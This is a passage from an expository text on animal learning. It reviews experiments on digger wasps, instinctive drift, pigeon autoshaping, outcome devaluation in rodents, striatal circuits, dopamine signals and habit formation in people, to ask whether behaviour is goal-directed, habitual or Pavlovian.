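Keijzer also collected the later tests, which different observers carried out on several species.

| Observer | Wasp | What happened when the observer kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | In some colonies the wasps never changed their routine; in another they took the prey straight in after a few moves |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | On each of three days she took the prey straight in after roughly four to seven moves |
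| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | The wasps repeated the visit up to 20 times, then took the prey in |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | The wasps repeated the visit no more than three or four times |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated the visit through all 15 moves, 10 took the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

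Brockmann's results are the most systematic. A little over half of the wasps got stuck, which fits neither the popular story nor its opposite.

Going back into the burrow may also serve a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Without the visit, such a wasp would need another way to turn. Brockmann argued that prey can get stuck if the wasp drags it in badly, and that repositioning it and going in again is almost certainly an adaptation to this. On sloping sand, prey often slides away even when no experimenter moves it. Teschner watched one wasp's caterpillar slide away six times. The seventh time, the wasp gripped it by the middle instead of the front, pulled it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned.

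That wasp changed her method but kept the same end, as one would expect of an animal pursuing a goal, though she is a single case. The wasps that merely stopped repeating are weaker evidence. Baerends explained both the repetition and the escape from it without assuming that the wasps had a goal. In his theory, an animal's internal state makes a particular group of actions available. A wasp in the state for drawing in prey has only a few such actions, so she tends to repeat them, but she can eventually switch to another one in the group.

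Keijzer suggests that the digger wasp story lasted partly because it suited opposite philosophies. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with its instincts, used it to separate insects from beings with minds. Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that minds are mechanisms too.

### Several nests at once

Moving a wasp's prey interferes with only a few seconds of her work. In 2025 Jeremy Field and colleagues published a study of how *Ammophila pubescens* on heathland in southern England organises its work over days. Baerends had studied the same species under an older name.

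The mother digs a burrow, puts a paralysed caterpillar inside, lays an egg on it and closes the entrance. Two to seven days later she comes back to check on the larva. If it is alive, she brings up to eight more caterpillars and then closes the nest for good. If it is dead, she lays a new egg and moves that nest to the back of the queue. She looks after several nests at different stages, 4.8 on average and sometimes as many as nine.

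The nests lie in bare sand, often among hundreds that belong to other females. According to the University of Exeter, only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. In Cosmos' *You probably don't want to know this, but wasp mums have remarkable memory*, the researchers report that mothers chose the nest with their eldest offspring in 81% of cases. When the researchers replaced the plugs that close the nests with plugs from other females' nests, the mothers still found their own nests without hesitating. They were therefore not relying on the smell or look of the plug, and had probably learned the positions of landmarks. Mothers fed their young out of order more often when they had more young or when a death had changed the order, which suggests a limit on memory rather than a different goal.

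The researchers also gave some mothers a larger first caterpillar. These mothers waited longer before bringing more food and used the time to start other nests. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, attributes the delay to the mothers inspecting the nest again. They remembered where their nests were and which offspring was oldest, but they looked to see how much food was left. The abstract adds that they relied on memory when an extra check would have exposed the young to parasites, and checked again when the risk was lower. Cosmos instead attributes the delay to memory, and Field says in the university's statement that the wasps remember what they fed their young.

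Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, tested the role of the inspection visit by offering wasps a paralysed caterpillar at the burrow. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 refused it, but just after, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. They conclude that acceptance depends on what the wasp has learned inside. The result fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if wasps accepted prey after any completed inspection, whatever they found. Baerends had already separated these explanations by replacing natural burrows with plaster ones and changing the number of caterpillars inside. The mothers adjusted how much they brought, sometimes into the following day.

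The species that repeated a visit up to twenty times in Baerends' other test can therefore also keep track of several nests and adjust to the needs of each. The popular story generalised from one rigid step to all of the wasp's behaviour. Still, the mother could respond to need without wanting an outcome, because an inherited rule such as "feed the oldest larva that still needs food", together with a good memory for places, would produce much the same schedule. None of these experiments tested whether she represents a larva's survival as a goal.

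### Coins handled as food

Instinct can also disrupt what an animal has learned. The psychologists Keller and Marian Breland used food rewards to train animals for exhibitions and advertising. After working with more than 6,000 animals from 38 species, they described their failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961). One failure involved a raccoon that had to put coins in a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin but had trouble letting go of it over the box. When it needed two coins for each reward, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without dropping them. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food.

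Pigs that had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank did well at first. Over weeks or months they slowed down, because they kept dropping the coins, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly two metres, and no longer earned enough food for the day. Some chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide, but at least a fifth of them dragged the capsules into the cage instead and pounded them on the floor, which earned them nothing.

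The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". The animals drifted towards the ways their species handle food. Raccoons can take the shell off a crayfish by rubbing it, pigs root for food in the ground, and chickens hammer seed pods and insects.

If the pig was carrying coins in order to eat, making it hungrier should have made it faster. When the Brelands tried this, the rooting grew stronger. Habit doesn't explain the change well either, since they had rewarded the pig for carrying and depositing coins. They accepted that accidental reward might explain why one chicken scratched at a platform when it only had to stand there until food arrived. The scratching always came before food, so the food could have strengthened it. But accidental reward can't explain why chickens pounded capsules when they got nothing for it, or why the unwanted behaviour so regularly resembled the way the species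 feeds.

These reports come from working trainers and had no control groups, and most of the chickens learned the capsule task. But the problem appeared in one pig after another. The raccoon and the pigs may well have wanted food all along, while an inherited way of handling food replaced the method they had learned for getting it.

The Brelands' account does not explain why the drift should begin only after the animal has mastered the task. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) suggest that the training itself produced the drift. In their view, behaviour closely linked to food had begun to appear before the food did, in response to objects that had previously meant nothing to the animal. The longer the training lasted, the more often a coin had come before food, and the more the pig treated the coin like food.

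### Pavlovian responses

This kind of learning is called Pavlovian, after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at signals that came before food. The animal learns that one thing predicts another, and the prediction triggers an inherited response. Pavlovian control differs from both goal-directed action and habit, most clearly when the response starts to prevent the animal from getting its reward.

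| Type of control | What the animal learns | Why it makes this response | If the response begins to cancel the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | What its action brings about | It expects the action to produce something it wants | It stops once it has learned what the action now does |
| Habitual | A link between a situation and a response | Reward has followed the response in this situation before | The response fades as it repeatedly goes unrewarded |
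| Pavlovian | That a signal predicts an outcome | Its species responds to such an outcome, or to signs of it, in this way | It continues as long as the signal still predicts the outcome well enough |

Pigeons provide the clearest evidence. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, shortly before giving hungry pigeons grain. The birds got the grain whatever they did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a 2026 review, reports that 68 of the 70 birds nevertheless pecked the lit key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pecking did not reliably develop when the light and food were not paired.

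The grain that followed the pecking might still have strengthened it by accident. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams ruled this out by cancelling the food whenever a bird pecked, the arrangement behind Heyes and Dickinson's cycles of pecking and stopping. Most of the birds kept pecking anyway. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one bird in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the available food. The paper's computer model combines planning with learned values for individual features, such as the light. It reproduces the behaviour of most of the birds with one group of settings, but needs a different group for the exceptional bird. The model shows that a mixture of the two systems could produce both results, but does not establish that it did so in these birds.

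In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon some trials with a red key, where a peck cancelled the food, and others with a white key, where pecking made no difference. They matched how often food came with the two colours. The birds were sensitive to the cancelling rule, but it did not stop them pecking. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), the same researchers found that rewarding particular pecks changed how often the birds made long pecks but not short ones. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that consequences control the long ones. If so, there is no single answer to whether a pigeon's pecking is goal-directed, because two types of control can produce pecks in the same bird.

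In another experiment, reported in *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973), one key colour signalled food and another signalled an electric shock, and a peck prevented whichever was due. The pigeons pecked at the food signal and lost the food, but did not peck at the shock signal and so received the shock. If they had chosen whether to peck based on the effects, they should have done the reverse. Pecking is part of how pigeons deal with food but not how they deal with danger, which explains both mistakes.

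The birds may have learned to peck at food earlier in life and only repeated this at the light. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested this by force-feeding chicks from hatching, so that they never approached or pecked at food or water themselves. When a lit key signalled food or water, the chicks approached it and made their species' typical feeding or drinking movements, but they did not do so when it signalled sand. This comes close to meeting Verplanck's challenge. The chicks had to learn what the light predicted, but they could not have learned the movements from their consequences, because they had never pecked at food or water before.

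Pavlovian responses usually help, because moving towards signs of food and away from signs of danger works well in most environments. They also occur in more complex animals and can affect thinking as well as movement. Researchers have used them to explain why people planning several moves ahead stop considering a sequence of moves as soon as it involves a large loss.

### Walking away from food to reach it

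Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested whether chicks could stop approaching food when approaching made it recede. He put hungry chicks, a few days old, one at a time in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. As each chick moved, a device moved the cup in the same direction, half as far as the chick for 20 chicks and twice as far for the other 20.

Let *d* be the starting distance to the cup, *x* how far the chick walks towards it, and *k* how far the cup moves for each unit the chick moves. The remaining distance is then:

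d − (1 − k)x

With *k* = ½, the distance to the cup is *d* − *x*/2, so the chick reaches it after walking twice the original distance. With *k* = 2, the distance is *d* + *x*, so every step forward takes the cup further away. The chick can then reach the cup only by walking away from it (negative *x*), and the cup catches up after the chick has walked a distance *d*.

Each chick had 100 trials over ten days, with up to a minute per trial to reach the food. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. The chicks whose cup moved half as far succeeded on 99% of trials when only the cup moved and on 94% when everything did. The chicks that had to walk away kept chasing the cup, and succeeded on 35% and 22% of trials respectively. When Hershberger switched the device off at the end, the same chicks reached the stationary cup on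 97% to 100% of trials, so they were hungry enough and able to walk to food.

Psychologists often cite the chicks as a case of Pavlovian approach, in which the sight of food triggers walking towards it, and the chicks keep walking even though this drives the food away. Hershberger instead treats approach as a feedback loop in which the chick intends to see the cup close by and automatically moves to reduce the gap. Reversing the effect of its steps makes each correction increase the error, like a thermostat wired to heat a room that is already too hot.

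The two explanations differ on whether the chick has a goal. On Hershberger's explanation, it has one, in the sense of a perception it intends to bring about, but the direction it walks to achieve this is built in. On the Pavlovian explanation, the sight of food can set the chick walking without the chick intending anything. On both, the chick fails the belief criterion, because the direction it walks does not depend on how its steps actually change its distance from the food. It might still satisfy the desire criterion. Feeding the chicks beforehand could show whether the chase depends on hunger, but even if it does, the chicks may not desire the food, because hunger could also strengthen an inherited response to food, as it strengthened the pigs' rooting.

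## The rat at the lever: telling goal-directed actions from habits

Feeding Hershberger's chicks beforehand would make them want all food less. A more precise test changes how much an animal wants one particular food. Psychologists have mostly used this test to find out whether rats trained to press a lever for food have learned that pressing brings food or have only learned to press.

### Making the food unwanted

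An outcome devaluation experiment has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for a food such as sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unwanted. One way is to let the rat eat some and then inject lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so that it comes to avoid the food. Another is to let it eat as much of that food as it likes just before the test.
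3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces food. The experimenter compares its presses with those of rats that still want the food.

A rat that presses to get pellets should press less than the comparison rats from the start. If the sight of the lever simply triggers pressing, the two groups should press equally, because the link between lever and press has not changed. The comparison is needed because all rats press less as the test goes on without food.

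The test must give no food, because a rat that got pellets could learn that each press led to something unpleasant, and this would weaken even a pure habit. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) shows how quickly this can happen. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in sequence, a lever press and a chain pull, and in one session the sequence earned them sugar solution. Half the rats were made ill with lithium chloride straight afterwards, and the rest six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, both groups performed the first action equally often. Two days after that, the sequence earned sugar again. The groups started out alike, but the rats that had been made ill straight after drinking soon cut back on both actions. An experimenter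 who had run only the test with sugar would have wrongly concluded that the first action was sensitive to devaluation from the start.

The opening action may still have been goal-directed. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after the sugar session, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. The rats that had tasted it again performed the opening action less. The others had not yet found out that they now disliked the sugar, just as Dickinson and Dawson's rats had to try a food while thirsty before thirst changed how they worked for it. Both groups performed the action just before the sugar less. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to a Pavlovian process, which affects responses close to the food more directly.

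A fall in pressing is evidence of goal-directed action only if it also depends on what the rat knows about the results of pressing. A rat might press less because it dislikes the whole box, which it associates with a food that made it ill. So Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, require further evidence that the fall depends on the link between action and outcome before they credit the rat with a belief. Robert Rescorla's experiments in the early 1990s provide such evidence. Rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one of the foods made them ill, they cut back on the action that had earned it. A dislike of the box could not explain why they cut back on that action in particular, since the lever and the chain were both inside the box.

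### Practice and schedules

In the earliest result, from 1980, Christopher Adams reported that rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed just as much in the test as rats that still liked them. This fit an old theory that all rewarded responses are habits. A year later, Adams and Dickinson found the opposite. They trained rats to press for sucrose pellets. Some rats then fell ill several times after eating the pellets, while control rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When pressing no longer produced pellets, the rats that had learned to avoid them pressed less than the control rats.

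In 1982, Adams found a way to reconcile these results. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned about 500 did not. Apparently, a rat that at first pressed for the pellets could come to press out of habit with more training.

In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams showed that the schedule of reward matters too. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses. For example, each press might have a one-in-ten chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable time, and the next press collects it. Rats trained on a ratio schedule pressed less after devaluation, while those trained on an interval schedule did not.

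The schedules differ in what a rat gains by pressing faster. With one press in ten paying, 20 presses a minute earn 2 pellets and 40 presses earn 4. On an interval schedule, if *T* is the average wait in minutes and the rat presses at random moments *B* times a minute, it earns:

pellets per minute = 1 / (T + 1/B)

With an average wait of half a minute, a rat that presses 20 times a minute earns 1.82 pellets a minute, and one that presses 40 times earns 1.90, about 5% more.

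In 1985 Dickinson used this difference to explain both findings. He proposed that an animal learns that its action causes the reward by experiencing how the reward varies with its responding. On an interval schedule, the reward varies little with responding. Early in training on either schedule, the rat presses a lot at some times and hardly at all at others, and the amount of food varies accordingly. After long practice, it presses at a steady rate and food arrives at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less. Pérez and Dickinson formalized this idea in *A theory of actions and habits*. In their model, the strength of goal-directed control depends on the correlation between the rate of responding and the rate of reward. A separate process builds the habit, and the two strengths add together.

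This explanation can also explain some cases in which long training does not produce habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many experiments have found no habit even after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats performed two actions for two different foods. A rat that switches between two actions keeps experiencing what happens when it stops performing one of them. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to alcohol.

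Other results are harder to explain this way. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days on an interval schedule and found that devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats with 8 days of training. Practice can't explain why the rats with 2 days of training were insensitive. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats working for sugar solution became insensitive but rats working for grain pellets did not, although both groups pressed at similar rates. This result is weak because each group had only five rats, but it suggests that something besides the relation between pressing and reward matters.

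Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, proposes that habits form because animals pay less attention to an action once other cues predict its reward well. His laboratory found that uncertainty about whether the reward would come prevented habits from forming. An unexpected reward or a new setting could also make an established habit goal-directed again. Interval schedules seem to conflict with this view, because they produce habits easily although the rat can't predict when food will come. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* reports that rats did not readily form a habit when food became available after a fixed 60 seconds, which required them to keep track of time. They did form one when the experimenters added cues that made timing unnecessary. Attention may therefore affect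 habit formation separately from how predictable the reward is.

Long training is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for insensitivity to devaluation. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally in people.

### Separate circuits

If habit and goal-directed control are different processes, damage to the brain might remove one and spare the other. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine tested this in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation* (2004) by studying rats with damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. They trained the rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which encourage habits, and then devalued the sucrose by pairing it with illness. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum,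 its upper outer part, came to avoid the sucrose no more strongly than rats with intact brains. But when tested without sucrose, only the rats with dorsolateral damage reduced their pressing. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum did not have this effect.

On its own, this result could mean that the damage made rats more sensitive to any change. Evidence from the prefrontal cortex makes that less likely, because damage to two neighbouring areas has opposite effects. Rats with prelimbic damage keep pressing for a devalued food even after little training, whereas rats with infralimbic damage still respond to devaluation after training that would normally produce a habit. Goal-directed control and habit therefore seem to depend on different circuits, and a rat with a damaged habit circuit can still act on what it knows about the outcome.

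### Five more hours of practice

Permanently damaging a brain area leaves it unclear whether the area is needed to form a habit or to carry it out. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, separated these possibilities by letting mice form the habit first and inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum only during the tests. They held the mice's heads still so that researchers could later follow the same neurons from day to day under a microscope.

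Thirsty mice pressed a lever for a tone and a small amount of a nutritional drink, chocolate for some and vanilla for others. At first every press produced this reward, until a mouse had pressed 50 times in an hour two days in a row. The mice then spent one day on an interval schedule with an average wait of 15 seconds, before the average rose to 30 seconds. Some mice trained on this final schedule for 2 days and others for 7, one hour a day. The main comparison included 27 mice.

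For the devaluation test, each mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes, either the flavour it had worked for or the other one. It then had ten minutes at the lever with no tone and no drink. Every mouse took the test both ways, with retraining in between. The researchers calculated an index:

index = presses after its own flavour / (presses after its own flavour + presses after the other flavour)

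For example, a mouse that pressed 10 times after drinking its own flavour and 30 times after drinking the other would score 0.25. A score of 0.5 means devaluation made no difference. The briefly trained mice pressed clearly less after drinking their own flavour, while the longer-trained mice showed no significant difference. Confusion between the flavours is unlikely to explain this, since a separate group of eight mice could tell them apart. The longer-trained mice had also tasted the drink while filling up on it, so they had a chance to learn that they wanted it less.

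In the omission test, a drink now arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait. In an hour, a mouse that never pressed could collect 180 drinks, while one that pressed every 15 seconds would get none. The longer-trained mice pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, during ten minutes without drinks.

The pigeons that lost food by pecking a lit key failed a similar test, and their pecking was Pavlovian. The mice might likewise have treated the lever as a sign of the drink. But Pavlovian responses often weaken when the food loses its value, and the longer-trained mice's pressing did not weaken when the drink lost its value. Failing both tests is therefore better evidence of habit than failing only one.

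In an experiment with 39 mice, the researchers used a virus to give neurons in the dorsolateral striatum an artificial receptor, through which a drug could suppress their activity. Control mice received a virus without the receptor, and then the same drug. Longer-trained control mice again ignored the devaluation. Longer-trained mice with a suppressed striatum pressed less after drinking their own flavour, and in the omission test they cut back as the briefly trained mice did. The control mice were also among the 27, so this experiment does not confirm the training effect fully independently.

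Slower pressing alone could explain why mice with a quieter striatum earned more drinks in the omission test, but not why they pressed more in the devaluation test when they had drunk the other flavour. The devaluation result also answers a general worry about such experiments, that an animal may fail to respond to devaluation because it is confused or has forgotten what its action earns. The longer-trained control mice had the same training, and the same retraining between tests, yet they stayed insensitive to devaluation. Since quietening the striatum was enough to make mice sensitive to it, the longer-trained mice probably still knew what pressing earned while the habit was controlling their behaviour.

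### Three learning rules

The result leaves open whether the habit circuit stores a value for pressing, built up from past rewards, or just a tendency to repeat the press. Three simple rules show the difference. Suppose every press in training brought one pellet worth 1, and the rat has practised so much that each quantity below has reached 1. Then illness reduces the pellet's value to 0.

Under model-based control, the value of pressing is worked out afresh from the chance *p* that a press brings a pellet and the pellet's present value *v*:

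Q = p × v

When *v* falls to 0, so does *Q*, before the rat has touched the lever again.

Under model-free control, the rat keeps a stored value for pressing and corrects it after each press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here *r* is the reward that followed the press, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The pellet's new value does not affect *Q* until the rat presses and experiences a result, so *Q* is still 1 at the first press of the test. No pellet comes, so *r* is 0, and with α at 0.1, *Q* falls to 1 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.9. After the next press it is 0.81.

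The third rule has no reward in it. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* gives a version in which habit strength *H* depends only on what the animal does:

H ← H + α(A − H)

In the simplest case, *A* is 1 when the rat presses and 0 when it does something else in the same situation. Each press leaves *H* at 1, whether it brings a good pellet, a bad one or nothing. *H* falls only when another influence makes the rat do something else.

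| Point in the experiment | Model-based value | Stored value | Habit strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pellet now worthless, before any press | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 press without food | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| After 5 presses without food | 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| After 10 presses without food | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |

The test gives no food because pellets would change the stored value differently in the two groups. If pellets arrived, *r* would be 0 for the rats that no longer wanted them and 1 for the others, so the groups would differ after a single press even if neither was looking ahead. Without pellets, the stored value falls in the same way for both groups, so rats relying on it should press equally whether or not they still want the pellets.

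With a simulated animal, a researcher can switch off learning altogether. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* does this after training, to test whether a change in the outcome's value affects behaviour immediately. It lowers the value from 1 to −1, since food that makes an animal ill is worse than no food. The model-based value of pressing would then be −1, so the animal should avoid the lever.

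An animal might rely on a stored value because using it takes little computation. As *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains, model-free control only has to look up a number, while model-based control has to search through the possible consequences of each action. However, the stored number can be out of date.

### Habits without values

Many researchers equate habits with model-free control, because a stored value explains why a trained rat ignores devaluation. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, argue that repetition alone can explain it. Their computer model strengthens whichever actions the animal has recently taken, without recording their outcomes. It reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation, a test in which the reward stops depending on the action. It also reproduces the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form.

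The devaluation test separates habits from goal-directed actions, but it can't show whether a habit comes from a stored value or a repetition rule, because both predict that devaluation will have no immediate effect. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues use other evidence in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. Animals and people tend to repeat their earlier choices whatever the feedback, which a repetition rule predicts directly. The brain signals that researchers have linked to model-free and model-based control also largely overlap, and they occur mainly in areas that goal-directed behaviour depends on. If model-free learning were the habit system, its signals should occur mainly in the areas that habits depend on.

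Repetition alone doesn't distinguish useful actions from useless ones, so an animal that only repeated itself would never learn to press for food. In the model that Miller and colleagues describe, goal-directed control first selects the rewarding action, and the habit system then learns it because the animal keeps performing it. The habit can therefore serve a purpose, such as getting food, without representing that purpose.

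In their simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part soon values B more, but the habit still favours A because the simulated animal has been choosing A. The two parts compete for each choice, with weights that change over time. Habit has gained weight during the long stable period, so the animal keeps choosing A for a while. Goal-directed control then regains weight, B becomes the usual choice, and the habit slowly changes to B as well. An observer who looked only at the stable periods before and after the swap would see the animal usually choosing the more rewarded action, and would have no reason to suspect a habit.

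The omission test may help decide between the rules. A mouse that presses often under omission gets no reward, so a stored value for pressing should fall and the mouse should press less. The longer-trained mice in the study by Manusky and colleagues kept pressing more than the others for an hour and again the next day, which fits a repetition rule better. But a stored value that changes slowly enough would produce the same result, and these experiments do not show how slowly it changes.

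### Dopamine and repetition

The repetition rule needs a signal corresponding to *A* − *H*, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly it was already inclined to do it. The brain chemical dopamine is better known for signalling the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which corresponds to *r* − *Q*. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found evidence in mice that some dopamine carries the repetition signal, which they call an action prediction error.

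Their mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go to the left or right port for a reward, depending on the pitch. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with rewards and dipped when an expected reward did not come. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to reward.

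Changes in the tail signal fit an error that shrinks as an action becomes more predictable, rather than a simple marker of movement. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal for the same movement grew again. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal.

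Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether this signal drives learning by using light to trigger extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that choice. The bias did not appear on the individual trials with stimulation, so the dopamine wasn't directly making the mice move in one direction. Stimulation had no effect when it came as the mice learned the outcome, and the mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received it. The extra dopamine seems to have strengthened the link between a sound and a movement without acting as a reward.

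In a computer model of the task, a system that learned only from action prediction errors never improved because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A system that learned from reward mastered the task alone, but the two together learned faster. The mice showed a similar shift from learning by reward to repeating past choices. Early in training, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect on their choices. The effect began to grow consistently once the mice were right more than 65% of the time, when they had a mostly correct pattern to repeat.

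The recordings do not yet link this signal to the habit that Manusky and colleagues switched off, which depended on the dorsolateral striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that dopamine linked to movement may work in the same way there, although they recorded responses to reward at the back of that area. They leave the question of whether the signal helps form habits to future work. Researchers could test this by blocking the signal while mice practise pressing a lever, then devaluing the reward. If repetition builds the habit through this signal, those mice should still press less after the devaluation, even with enough practice to make other mice insensitive to it.

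## Habits and planning in people

After a week of daily practice, mice pressed a lever for a drink they no longer wanted. Psychologists have tried for years to produce the same change in people, using snacks, money and electric shocks, and have mostly failed. Yet people report that they begin about two-thirds of their everyday actions out of habit. The laboratory tests measure whether people keep doing something after they stop wanting the result, while the surveys measure how often people think they start an action out of habit.

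### Three days of pressing for snacks

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed, and was tested on the keys again without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had filled up on. The three-day group kept pressing for it, as rats do after long training.

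De Wit and colleagues reported five failures, two of which were close copies of this experiment. In one, 51 people in the Netherlands worked for chocolates and popcorn. The three-day group pressed 11,407 times on average during training and the one-day group 2,105 times, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack by similar amounts.

Tricomi's participants heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, while de Wit's team repeated the instruction every day. Tricomi's one-day group therefore heard it on the day of the test, and the three-day group two days earlier. The original result might reflect a forgotten instruction instead of a habit, although de Wit and colleagues suspect the detail is minor. With about 15 people in each group, the result could also have been due to chance.

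In two larger follow-up studies, Pool and colleagues ran the experiment at several laboratories, and a team led by Rani Gera ran it in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had. Scanners can be stressful, and stress may encourage habits. Neither team found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But both found that most individuals, in the short- and long-training groups alike, hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill. They concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that two more days of training after the first add little.

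### Was the snack really unwanted?

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) suggest instead that many of these people were still pursuing the food. They did not have to eat what they earned, so they could press for a snack to have later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or in a hurry, and others may have pressed because they were bored. In an earlier experiment, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would want them again.

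To remove these motives, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money. Students pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, which added equally to their pay. One group trained for two blocks on one day, and the other for 12 blocks over three days. A message then told them that one of the two treasures would now reduce their pay. No treasure appeared in the test that followed. The researchers analysed data from 107 people, after excluding 16 who had not learned which image went with which treasure.

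Both groups pressed far less for the treasure that now cost them money, and the amount of training made no significant difference to how selectively they cut back. A statistical method classified 71 of the 107 people as having clearly adjusted. These were 31 of the 55 people with one day of training (56%) and 40 of the 52 with three days (77%), so if anything the longer training made people more flexible. Most of the remaining 36 had also adjusted to some degree. The method misclassified a few people who never pressed for the devalued treasure, because they had pressed so little during training that their rate could drop by almost nothing.

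People who rated the devalued treasure relatively highly also tended to change their behaviour less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments. The rank correlations were weak, at 0.32 in their own data and 0.20 and 0.28 in the older data, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The true relation may be stronger, because ratings of pleasantness are a crude measure of wanting, but no one has shown that a lingering appetite explains most of the persistent pressing.

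Another weakness of the comparison between money and food is that no group in the new experiment ate snacks. A message warning of a loss may also make people stop and think more than a full stomach does. Still, the money experiment makes it hard to argue that this kind of task reliably creates strong habits in a day. If it did, most people should have kept collecting the treasure that now led to a loss.

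Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that habits should not form within a day, since an animal that acquired them that fast would often be stuck with the wrong one. Two other results make this less certain. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* reports that, in 199 people, patterns of activity in the posterior putamen, a part of the striatum, during training predicted who would later ignore devaluation. The researchers take this as a sign that some people form habits rapidly, though the same activity might reflect how eagerly a person was working for the reward. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one version and about 30% from another.

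### When pressing starts to cost rewards

An experimenter can keep the reward's value the same and change what the action does, as in the omission test with mice. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) did this in three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students, reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data.

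During training, a key press had a 60% chance of earning coins, and not pressing earned nothing. In the first experiment, each student practised over three days, with one shape on the screen for 24 two-minute blocks and another for 6. In the test, a press still had a 60% chance of earning coins, but not pressing now had a 90% chance, so the best policy was not to press.

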